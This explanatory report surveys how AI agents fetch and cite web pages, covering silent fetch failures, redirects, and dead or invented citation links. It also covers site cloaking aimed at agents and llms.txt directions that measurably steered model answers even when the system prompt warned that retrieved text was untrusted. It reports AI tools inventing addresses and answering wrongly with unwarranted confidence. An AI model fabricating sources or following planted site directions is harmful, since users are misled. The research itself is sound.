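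The evidence on consent walls is older and less clear. Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *BrowserArena*, gave five models 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed a privacy banner. DeepSeek-R1, the only model that could not see screenshots, never detected the banner but marked its tasks as complete more often than any other model. Anupam and colleagues conclude that it failed to recognise that its work was unfinished. But the banner may have covered the screen while leaving the text readable in the page's code, as overlay paywalls do. The study did not check the answers to these tasks, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

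Silent failures can also distort checks of other systems' citations. Zhang used 6,156 pairs from ExpertQA, each made up of a claim and a cited web address. A model judged whether the source passage saved in 2023 supported the claim, and whether the best-matching part of the live page still did. A source has *silently drifted* if the saved passage supported the claim but the live page no longer does.

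When Zhang accepted every HTTP 200 response as the real page, 274 of 1,254 supported claims (21.9%) appeared to have drifted. Of these, 217 were unusable responses, such as error pages and bot tests. Without the unusable responses, 57 of 981 claims (5.8%) had drifted. A citation checker that relies on status codes would therefore report almost four times as much drift, because it would count many pages as changed without having received their content.

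The error could also skew comparisons between AI systems. Some systems in ExpertQA found sources through Google, while others used a fixed collection of web pages called Sphere. Sources from Sphere were harder to fetch, so the systems that used it would look worse in a test that re-fetches citations, even if their original sources were sound. Both methods used the same model to judge drift, and its mistakes may account for part of the difference between 21.9% and 5.8%.

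### Cheap checks

Zhang tested several ways of detecting an unusable response from the static fetch. The simplest flags any page with too little visible text, which works because bot tests and empty shells tend to be short.

Another check requests a made-up address on the same site. If the site returns a 200 status, the tool compares that response with the page it originally requested by counting the three-word sequences they share. A close match suggests that the site sends the same filler for every address. The check doesn't help on a site that correctly returns an error for missing pages.

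A tool can also check for redirects from an article's address to the homepage, but only 42 of the 172 soft 404s involved one. Searching for phrases typical of bot tests found half of the challenges in the reviewed sample but no shells or substitute pages. Phrase lists also work poorly on unbranded error pages. Gundelach and colleagues were blocked by 110 sites on Akamai's network and could not identify a bot-detection vendor from the responses of 103 of them.

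The best combination of checks flagged a page if it redirected to the homepage, resembled the response to a made-up address, or had fewer than 930 characters of text. Adding the phrase search did not help.

Zhang also tried three methods that learn from or interpret the text. The first asked Qwen3-32B, a general language model, to name the type of response. The second was a simple statistical classifier trained on words, character patterns and the results of the checks that take little compute. The third was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model trained for this task.

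In the results below, *recall* is the percentage of unusable responses a check catches, and *false alarms* is the percentage of usable pages it flags by mistake. The reviewed sample had 68 unusable pages, 31 responses to made-up addresses and 195 usable pages.

| Check | Recall, pages only | Recall, with made-up addresses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 81 | 76 | 7 |
| Comparison with a made-up address | 7 | 35 | 3 |
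| Redirect to the homepage | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Challenge phrases | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Best combination | 79 | 86 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B, asked for the type | 50 | 57 | 6 |
| Statistical classifier | 87 | 91 | 13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 82 | 82 | 13 |

For real pages, checking only the length of the text worked about as well as combining all the checks. The other checks mainly help with addresses that don't exist, so they are most useful to an agent that guesses addresses or follows old links.

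The statistical classifier caught the most unusable responses, but it also flagged more than twice as many usable pages as the combination did. Among cited sources, it wrongly flagged 27% of the usable pages. When Zhang adjusted the thresholds to give each method a 5% false-alarm rate on the reviewed sample, the combination caught 84% of the unusable responses and the classifier caught 69%. A developer can therefore start with the checks that need little computation, with little loss in performance.

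### Why a language model misses empty shells

Qwen3-32B recognised 92% of the bot challenges but only a third of the shells. A challenge usually contains words that identify it, such as "verify you are human". A shell of the bridge article might have the right headline, the newspaper's menu, a short description and a copyright notice, but nothing to indicate that the story is missing.

Qwen3-32B probably needed something to compare the page with. DeepSeek had an excerpt from the rendered page when it made the original labels, but Qwen3-32B had only the static text. A summariser that relies on static fetches also has no rendered page for comparison. Newer models may do better, especially if they can reason before answering. Zhang had switched reasoning off for Qwen3-32B.

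The length check caught 88% of the shells without interpreting them. It misses shells with a lot of surrounding text. Nine of the fourteen failures that the best combination missed were such shells, including sports pages that had long menus but needed a script to load the scores.

### When to render the page

A rendered fetch produced the main content for 75% of the pages that had returned an empty shell. It also got a 200 status for 43.5% of the pages that had refused the static client, although some of those responses may have been unusable too.

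However, a browser can fail where a simple download succeeds. For 6.5% of the pages with good static text, the rendered fetch did not return the content. Sometimes it returned no text, and sometimes the site sent a block page or covered the content with a consent notice. Even a rendered page that looks complete may lack content. When an author opened 47 of the pages in an ordinary desktop browser, 3 had content that the automated browser had missed.

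Rendering a page takes about twelve times as long as a static fetch, so Zhang simulated a tool that tries a static fetch first and renders the page only if a check flags it. The simulation used 920 held-out pages whose static fetch had returned a 200 status, and it relied on the automatic labels.

| Policy | Pages whose content the tool obtained (%) | Pages rendered (%) | Average seconds per page |
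|---|---|---|---|
| Never render | 74.3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Always render | 80.3 | 100 | 20.6 |
| Render if the best combination flags the page | 81.4 | 19.6 | 5.8 |
| Render if the statistical classifier flags it | 81.6 | 22.9 | 6.6 |
| Render if the trained Qwen3-1.7B flags it | 81.8 | 23.6 | 6.7 |

Selective rendering did slightly better than rendering everything, because it kept the good static text from pages where the browser failed. With the best combination, 7.8% of the pages were unusable but passed the check. For a further 10.8%, the tool rendered the page and still did not get the content. Unless the tool also checks the rendered text, those pages could reach the summariser as if they were complete.

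### An example with 100 requests

Suppose an agent requests 100 pages with the same mix as Zhang's and uses the best combination of checks that take little compute. About 60 requests return HTTP status 200, and about 13 of those responses are unusable.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Refused with 401, 403 or 429 | 21 to 22 |
| Dead, excluded by robots.txt or failed in another way | 18 |
| Status 200, has the content, passes the check | 45 |
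| Status 200, has the content, flagged by mistake | 2 to 3 |
| Status 200, lacks the content, caught | 10 |
| Status 200, lacks the content, missed | 2 to 3 |

With the check, about one in eighteen of the pages the model reads is unusable, compared with about one in five without it. For an answer based on ten pages, the chance that at least one is unusable drops from about 90% to 43%, if failures are independent. In Zhang's data, failures are concentrated on a few hosts, which suggests that they often aren't independent. Some answers would therefore have several bad pages and others none.

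The example takes its number of unusable pages from the automatic labels. If those labels overcount as much as the review suggests, about 10 of the 60 responses are unusable, and the check misses about 2 of them.

### What tools and logs record

An agent can respond sensibly to a failure only if its software reports it. Anthropic's documentation from mid-2026 lists error codes for its fetch tool that cover bad addresses, HTTP errors and unsupported formats, but none for a page that arrives without its content. Google's documentation for Firebase, its platform for app developers, describes a retrieval status, such as success or unsafe, for each address that Gemini opens, but doesn't explain how the tool would classify a page without its content.

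Logs based on such reports are a poor guide to silent failures. *Why source access failed*, from Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, analyses 59,764 agent operations. They come from Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026), in which seven combinations of model and software answered questions about 161 buying decisions. One combination's own software caused 67.7% of the 8,821 explicit failures by denying searches and page requests, so the total is not a good measure of how websites treat agents.

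All 93 failures caused by an unsupported format involved Markdown and OpenAI's Codex, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's search tool rejects Markdown files. Latent Space found only four cases in which the returned text was a bot test. The sites may have been unusually open to agents, or the logs may have missed bot tests that the tools accepted as successful downloads.

Zhang recommends that fetch tools label every response with its type, such as content, challenge or shell. With that label, Codex could have looked for the citation count elsewhere or told the user that a bot test had stopped it.

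## How do redirects and dead links separate a citation from its source?

An agent can download a complete article and still cite it with a link that leads to a different page or to no page at all. Redirects are one cause. Dead links and addresses that never existed are another, and researchers have measured these in much more detail.

### How a redirect works

A server redirects a client by sending a status code in the 300s and a new address, which the client then requests. Codes 301 and 308 mark a *permanent* redirect, so the client should use the new address from then on. Codes 302 and 307 mark a *temporary* redirect, so the client should keep the old address. A newspaper might use a permanent redirect after reorganising its archive and a temporary one while repairing its site.

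A page can also redirect the client from within, using either a *refresh* instruction that loads another address after a few seconds or a script that does the same. Either way, the first response is an ordinary page with status 200. A browser follows the redirect so quickly that the reader may not notice, but a static fetch doesn't run the script and may ignore the refresh instruction too. The fetch then fails silently, returning the text of the first page, which may be only "Please wait".

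Link shorteners and tracking links depend on redirects. A *link shortener* stores a long address under a short code. A *tracking link*, common in newsletters and advertisements, goes first to a server that records the click and then sends the client to the destination. Each puts another company between the link and the page, and some shorteners let the link's creator later change the destination without changing the short link.

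Suppose a user gives an agent a short link from the local newspaper's newsletter and asks for a summary of the bridge article.

| Request | Address | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The short link | 302, to a tracking address |
| 2 | The tracking address | 302, to the article's old address on the newspaper's site |
| 3 | The old address | 301, to the article's new address |
| 4 | The new address | 200, with the article |

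The agent requested the short link and reached the new address. If it also ran a search, and the search service still lists the old address, the summary may cite the old one. For now, the short link and both addresses open the same article, but each can fail independently. If the shortening service closes, the user's link stops working. If the newspaper drops its old redirects, the cited address returns a 404 even though the article is still online.

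### Chains that end at the wrong page

When a site redirects a deleted article's address to the homepage, an agent may cite the homepage for a claim that came from the article. A redirect can also lead to a real article on a similar subject. Suppose a newspaper replaces last year's report on repairs to a bridge with a regularly updated page about this year's closure, and redirects the old address there. An agent looking for the cost of last year's repairs may report this year's estimate. Because the new page is on the same site and its text is complete, a check for short or empty pages would not catch the mistake, but comparing the page's title and date with those in the search result might.

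A site can also change owners. The owner rents the domain name, usually by the year, and if they stop paying, someone else can register it. The new holder may *park* the domain with a placeholder or advertisements, though such pages were rare in Zhang's tests. A new holder who publishes articles is harder to detect, because there may be no redirect, in which case the addresses requested, reached and cited are identical. Other sites' old links still lead there, so an agent could attribute the new owner's text to a newspaper that closed years ago.

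A link can also pass a safety check and then lead elsewhere. The check and the fetch are separate requests, and whoever controls a redirect can change its destination between them. Even without such a change, a tool that checks only the first address can approve a link to a trusted site and then follow a redirect away from it. Some trusted sites have *open redirects*, pages that forward visitors to any address written into the link. An attacker can use one to make a link that starts with a well-known name but leads to the attacker's page.

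The citation studies described below don't report how many links passed through a redirect, so they can't show how often these failures affect an answer.

### How fetch tools treat a new host

A tool can reduce the risk by treating a redirect to another host as a new request, as the 2025 version of Claude Code did. According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, the tool checked with an Anthropic service before each fetch whether it could open the domain, so a request to a new host would have triggered its own check. The disadvantage is an extra step in which the model has to decide whether to trust a host it may know only by name.

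Some open-source agents follow the chain of redirects themselves. *koda-core 0.3.2*, part of a programming agent called Koda, allows up to ten redirects and limits the whole fetch to 15 seconds. According to a comment in the code, the original version did not repeat its safety check at each redirect, which is the weakness described above. *oy-cli 0.10.6* also stops after ten redirects and checks the host at each one. It returns the address of the response along with the text, so the model can cite the page it reached.

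An October 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation for its API fetch tool doesn't mention redirects. Each result includes an address and the time of retrieval, but developers can't tell from the documentation whether that address is the first or the last in a redirect chain. They also can't tell whether their list of allowed domains applies to every redirect. The tool rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, which could exclude some tracking links.

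### Dead links and invented links

When a citation leads to an error page, either the page has disappeared or the model made up the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tells the two apart using the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages.

They requested each cited address under an ordinary browser's name. They classed an address as *non-resolving* if it returned an error in the 400s or 500s, timed out or failed to connect. They made an exception for 403 responses, which mostly came from working sites that block bots. They then looked up each non-resolving address in the archive. An address with a saved copy from any date was *stale*, and an address with none was *hallucinated*, or invented. Therefore:

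non-resolving = stale + invented

The main comparison used answers that ten models had already given to DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Two were *deep research agents*, which run many searches and write long reports. The other eight used a simpler form of search. All figures except the number of addresses are percentages.

| Model | Addresses | Non-resolving | Invented | Stale |
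|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
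| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

Together, the deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the other models. However, almost three-quarters of the deep research addresses came from Google's agent. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight simpler systems, so the gap may be due more to Google's agent than to deep research in general. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not check this from outside.

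The four GPT models together produced about 110 addresses that did not resolve, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models fabricated them all. But a real address copied with one wrong character would also fail to resolve and be missing from the archive, and the archive lacks many pages that did exist. The total share of non-resolving links is therefore more reliable than its division into stale and invented links.

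Some invented addresses will also have escaped the count, because an address that returns a soft 404 looks live.

Rao and colleagues also gave questions from ExpertQA to three newer models, which produced 168,021 URLs. Of these, 4.2% failed to resolve for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. The URLs came from the data each company's search tool returned, which can include many pages that the answer never cites; GPT-5.1 averaged 46.4 URLs per question. The ExpertQA rates therefore partly measure how up to date the search services were.

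### A tool that checks links

Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a small program that an agent can run on its own citations. It labels a link "live" if the address returns 200, "dead" if it returns 404 but has an archived copy, "likely hallucinated" if it returns 404 and has no archived copy, and "unknown" for any other response. In a trial on 435 ExpertQA questions, the three newer models could use urlhealth to find and replace bad links before giving a final answer.

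The paper reports that the share of non-resolving links fell by a factor of 6 to 79, to below 1% for every model, but its results table doesn't quite match. The figures below are percentages, except for the reduction.

| Model | Non-resolving before | Non-resolving after | Reported reduction | Dead or likely hallucinated, from the results table | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 6.4 times | 0.5 | 20.2 |
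| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 | 79 times | 0.7 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 26 times | 2.4 | 19.7 |

According to the results table, GPT-5.1 improved about sevenfold but did not get below 1%. The other two models stay below 1% in both sets of figures.

Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links from the earlier ExpertQA run in an automated browser and found that 11% were dead. If the same share applies to the trial, another 1% to 2% of each model's links were dead. Part of the improvement may also come from shorter source lists, since GPT-5.1 gave only 11.1 links per question in the trial.

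A model also has to act on urlhealth's results. In an early experiment, the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 invented addresses remained, and 7.5% of its final links were not live. For a capable model, the check takes little effort and removes most of the dead links it can identify.

### What a live link leaves open

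A live link proves only that a server answered at that address. The page may have changed since the agent read it, or it may never have supported the claim. The agent may not have used it at all. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and colleagues which found that, for up to 57% of citations, the model wrote from memory and then cited a page that seemed to match.

Many users won't discover a dead or misdirected link for themselves. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Evidence on whether citations lead to the right page, and whether that page supports the answer, comes mainly from researchers and journalists who opened the links.

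### The Tow Center test of 2025

In February 2025, the Tow Center tested whether eight AI search tools could identify a news article from an excerpt. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports the results. Researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and URL, for 1,600 queries in all. The task was easy for an ordinary search engine, because they had chosen excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results.

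The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer.

Bad links were common even when a tool found the right article. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's responses cited invented or broken addresses. Grok 2 tended to link to the publisher's homepage instead of the article, so a check for dead links would not have caught the error.

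Some tools cited copies of articles instead of the originals. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of three of the ten Texas Tribune articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with the publisher. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, even though USA Today blocked its crawler. A summary of a copy can be accurate, but the copy may lack later corrections, and the original publisher loses the visit.

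These results are now mainly of historical interest because the companies have since replaced the models. The researchers also ran each query only once, and the task was unusual, since few people paste in a paragraph to find out where it came from. But the test shows why readers need to check separately whether the publisher's name is correct and whether the link works.

### The EBU and BBC study

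The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants on more typical questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, collecting answers in 14 languages in May and June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the assistant mixed opinion with fact or added its own slant.

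They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The sourcing problems included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no sources.

Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing problem, with significant faults in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the combined rate would be about 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers and made incorrect or unverifiable statements about its sources in 54%. For example, it attributed several claims about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC.

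The questions may have contributed to the false attributions, because each began with a request to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible. EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster in its text without finding a suitable page. Ordinary users rarely ask for a particular outlet, so they might see fewer false attributions of this kind.

The study also found that ChatGPT and Copilot produced convincing addresses that did not exist, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles on polarising topics. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but the answer referred to only three. The other six included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak, and all nine pages could have passed a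 test for live links.

The share of answers to the BBC's own questions that contained a significant problem had fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier BBC study. There seems to have been no later round of the international study. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures. By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey used AI chatbots for news.

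### Claim support in Google's AI Overviews

In a newer study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) examined the summaries that Google shows above its search results. They entered 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, received 7,583 overviews, and downloaded the pages that the overviews cited.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compared each with the text of all the pages its overview cited. Two people checked a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with 98.

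| Verdict | Claims (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6 | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for best original screenplay |
| Supported in broader terms | 4.4 | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4 | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024, where another page gives 2023 |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7 | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, where the page describes a loop around it |
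| Absent from the cited pages | 7.0 | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% of claims without proper support. This figure is not directly comparable with the 31% in the EBU study, because EBU counted answers and Xu and colleagues counted claims. An overview contained about 13 claims on average, and 58% of the overviews had at least one unsupported claim, though the median one had support for 93% of its claims.

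The 11.0% may be too high for two reasons. Xu and colleagues did not download pages from social media and video sites, so a claim that came from YouTube could appear unsupported. If all such claims were supported, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. They also fetched some pages hours or days after the overview appeared, so a claim that matched the original page could appear unsupported if the page had since changed. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, only 48% of claims had support, probably because the forecasts had changed.

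The method is also lenient because it accepts a claim if any page cited in the overview supports it, even if the link beside the claim leads to a different page. A reader who clicks that link may not find the claim, so the share of individual citations that fail could be higher.

### Two different errors

Suppose a user asks when the Mill Street Bridge will reopen. An agent that follows a redirect to last year's article might answer "in June", accurately summarising the wrong page. Another agent might open the correct article, which gives the reopening day as Saturday, but answer "Sunday". The studies differ in which of these errors they can detect.

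| Study | Faithful summary of the wrong page | Wrong summary of the right page |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Passes if the link is live | Passes if the link is live |
| CJR | Counts as an error if the article or address is wrong | Not tested |
| EBU | May count as a sourcing, accuracy or context problem | May count as a sourcing or accuracy problem |
| Xu and colleagues | Counts as supported | Counts as unsupported |

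An agent can therefore make few unsupported claims and still read the wrong pages. Using better sources doesn't guarantee a better summary either. Xu and colleagues found little relation between the credibility of the cited sites and whether the claims matched them.

The two errors also need different remedies. The agent has to check that the final URL, title and date match the user's request before it answers, so that it doesn't summarise last year's article. A checker can catch the "Sunday" error only by comparing the answer with the text the agent received, because the live page may have changed since then.

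## Do websites show agents a different page?

A site that uses cloaking may show an agent and its user different pages at the same address, even when the agent receives a complete page and cites a working link. Popular sites refuse agents that identify themselves by name far more often than they show them altered text. Deceptive pages for agents are easy to build, but researchers have found very few in use.

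### From search spam to agents

Spammers developed cloaking to cheat search engines. Wang and Ma (2006) describe in *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* how spammers sent search-engine crawlers a page designed to rank well and sent human visitors a different one. A crawler might receive an article about mortgages while a person who clicked the result got an online casino. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, by Wu and Davison, proposed in the same year downloading each page as a crawler and as a browser, then examining the pairs that differed. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues describe in *Cloak of Visibility* how malicious sites also used cloaking to hide from security companies' crawlers.

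People could notice search spam because they eventually opened the page. Someone who wanted mortgage advice and landed on a casino site knew that something was wrong. An agent's user reads only the answer, so nobody sees the page that the agent read. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) argue in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* that this makes agents an easier target than search engines. If a newspaper's server sent only agents a page saying that the Mill Street Bridge was open, a user who checked the link would find an article about the closure and probably blame the agent for misreading it.

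Sites can also have ordinary reasons to treat bots differently. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) gives the example of sites that don't want bots to collect their prices. Some people defend a site's right to choose what it tells each audience, while others worry about the loss of transparency, particularly when the site is powerful.

### How a site recognises an agent

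A server can most easily recognise an agent by the name it declares in the User-Agent string, such as ChatGPT-User. Anyone can copy that name, so the server may also check the network address. Several AI companies publish the addresses their agents use, and a request from a data centre is less likely to come from a person at home.

A server can also examine a client's *fingerprint*, the combination of technical details its software reveals. When a client opens an encrypted connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports, and the methods and their order often identify the software. If the client runs scripts, the site can collect more details, such as fonts, plugins and screen size. Finally, a site can watch how the visitor behaves.

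Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six web agents to test sites with different defences. Some agents got past every defence, but their connection, request and browser details together distinguished all six from people and from each other. Attempts to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect because they introduced new oddities.

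Websites can identify agents by their behaviour, even when the agents use the same browser. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test site. Some agents pasted whole answers into forms, jumped to a button without moving the mouse, or scrolled in instant leaps. A classifier trained on these differences detected all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's bot detection caught one.

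Both studies used test sites, so they show that a site could recognise these agents, but not that real sites use the signals to change their pages. The classifier also needs the visitor to type, scroll or click. An agent that only downloads the page's code gives the site much less to examine, although its failure to run scripts is a clue.

### How to separate cloaking from ordinary change

Chen, Chen and Karray tested whether real sites show agents a different page. They started with the 10,000 most popular domains in the Tranco ranking of 18 October 2026 and got usable results from 4,705 distinct sites. On each site they requested the homepage and up to two other pages under sixteen identities, including an ordinary Chrome browser, AI agents and search crawlers. In the main test, every request came from the same network and used the same client, and almost all differed only in the User-Agent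 string.

News headlines, advertisements and timestamps change between any two visits, so comparing one agent copy with one browser copy would not show whether the site treats agents differently. The study requested each page as Chrome at the start and end of a one-to-two-minute sequence, and as the other identities in random order in between. The difference between the two Chrome copies shows how much the page ordinarily changes.

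To compare two copies, Chen, Chen and Karray broke the main text of each into overlapping five-word sequences. The difference d between two copies is one minus the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in either. It is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no sequence in common. The agent's score is then:

Δ = min[d(first Chrome copy, agent copy), d(last Chrome copy, agent copy)] − d(first Chrome copy, last Chrome copy)

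Suppose the two Chrome copies of the bridge article differ by 0.10 because the related headlines have changed. If the agent's copy differs from the nearer one by 0.12, Δ is 0.02, which is below the study's threshold of 0.05. If the agent's copy lacks half the article and the difference is 0.55, Δ is 0.45 and the page counts as altered. A second score is the number of words in sentences that appear only in the agent's copy, again minus the page's ordinary change. This score can detect a short addition to a long article.

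Comparing only two Chrome copies may underestimate how much a page changes, so Chen, Chen and Karray made a third Chrome request at a random point in the sequence and scored it as if it came from an agent. Any difference flagged in this third copy is a false alarm, because the site received the same browser identity each time. They used half the sites to set thresholds that would flag the third copy on no more than 1% of sites. On the other half, it was flagged on 0.9%.

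Without this correction, a simple comparison flagged the third Chrome copy on 7.2% of sites and the AI identities on 7.7% to 8.9%, so nearly all of the apparent cloaking would have been ordinary change. With the correction, the method still found 97% of the differences the researchers planted on test pages, but only 42% of the smallest deletions.

### What popular sites sent

ChatGPT-User received the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. The results for a selection of identities were as follows:

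| Name in the request | Sites that refused it (%) | Sites that altered a page (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, third request | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Firefox | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Invented research bot | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude-User | 17.7 | 3.2 |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3 | 3.4 |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| Googlebot | 21.6 | 5.3 |
| GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler | 26.2 | 4.3 |
| ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler | 27.8 | 4.1 |

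The researchers did not represent the companies behind these names, so the bots using them were impostors. Sites refused the false Googlebot about as often as the false ChatGPT-User, which suggests that many sites reject any request that uses a famous bot name but comes from the wrong address. They refused the invented bot, which claimed no company's name, much less often.

Most alterations were not specific to AI either. The alteration rate for the invented bot was 2.9%, so an AI name added at most 1.7 percentage points. Many of the altered pages were shorter or different versions served to anything that didn't look like a browser. A few alterations helped the agent by giving the bot a page with the text already in it, where Chrome's static fetch received an empty shell that needed scripts.

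Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver and protect pages for other companies' sites, handled 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Behind Akamai, the refusal rate was 32% for the invented bot and 45% for ChatGPT-User, which suggests general bot filtering. Behind Cloudflare, the rates were 0.9% and 27%, which suggests a rule targeting known bot names.

A site's robots.txt file is a poor predictor of these refusals. On-demand agents met 88% of their refusals at sites whose files did not disallow the agent, and 62% of the sites that did disallow such an agent served it anyway. Software can usually detect a refusal, since 82% of refusals of AI identities arrived with status 403.

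The main figures depend on where the requests came from. In a smaller sample of homepages, 16.0% refused ChatGPT-User from a home connection and 11.9% from a data centre. Among less popular sites, ranked from 10,000 to one million, 7.8% to 10.9% refused on-demand agents. The ranking of the identities by refusal rate hardly changed with the network, so the finding that an agent's name affects whether sites refuse it is more reliable than any single percentage.

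### When the agent can prove its name

Chen, Chen and Karray tested a real agent by using Anthropic's fetch tool to request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of Claude-User. The tool retrieved 77% of them. It declined to fetch another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and sites blocked only 2%. Among 60 pages that had served the imitation, the tool retrieved 95%.

The refusal rates in the table therefore greatly overestimate how often sites refuse Anthropic's verified agent. If the 77% applied equally to all sites that refused the name, Claude's tool would fail to get pages from about 4% of popular sites instead of 17.7%. Results may differ for other companies' agents, because the study tested only Anthropic's.

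Developers who build an agent on their own servers don't have Anthropic's published addresses, and sites refuse their agents more often when the agents identify themselves honestly. When the imitation agents used the Chrome name on the same software and network, 61% of the refusals disappeared. This gives developers a reason to disguise their agents, which is a violation under the AgentHeal benchmark. It also makes the agent name less useful to site owners who want to treat honest agents well.

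### Effects on answers

The study then tested whether the differences mattered to a user. Six open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, wrote a three-sentence summary of each page and answered a question about what the site offered. They did this once using the agent's copy and once using each of two Chrome copies. Another model judged whether a user would get materially different information.

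Even two Chrome copies sometimes led to materially different answers, at rates of up to 25%. Chen, Chen and Karray subtracted this rate from the rate for the agent's copy, which gives these ranges across the six models:

| What the agent received | Additional pages with a materially different answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A refusal | 83 to 100 |
| A shortened page | 61 to 78 |
| A replaced page | 31 to 60 |

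The figure for refusals is less alarming than it looks, because the test counts an agent that honestly reports a block page the same way as one that invents a summary. The test also gave the models no chance to look for another source. Shortened pages are more worrying, because the agent's copy may not show that text is missing. That result comes from pages already flagged in the study, so it applies to the few sites that alter their pages, not to the web as a whole.

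The sample had 331 altered pages and 38 refusals. A second judge agreed with the first on 88% of comparisons and also found an effect for every kind of change and every model. The direction of the result is therefore reliable, even if individual figures are rough.

### Directions in llms.txt

Site owners can also address models openly through an llms.txt file, which lists the site's pages and can include advice on how to describe the site. Anyone can open the file, but ordinary visitors have no reason to. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a page to Chrome, 1,144 published an llms.txt file. On about 70 sites, the file included instructions for models on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over other sources, or which of its products to recommend.

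Chen, Chen and Karray took 66 of these directions and had a model write 118 questions to which they would be relevant. The same six models answered each question from the site's homepage and the relevant part of its llms.txt file, once with the direction included and once without it. The judge was not told which version it was grading. In half of the trials, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) included a warning that retrieved text was untrusted.

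| System prompt | Answers consistent with the direction, when removed (%) | When kept (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.0 | 56.9 | 6.9 |
| With the warning | 46.8 | 53.5 | 6.7 |

About half the answers matched the direction even when the models had not seen it, perhaps because the homepage already made the same claims. The file's influence is therefore only the increase in matches when the models did see it, about seven more answers per 100 questions of this kind. The 95% confidence intervals for this increase are 3.2 to 11.0 percentage points with the plain prompt and 2.8 to 11.2 with the warning, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

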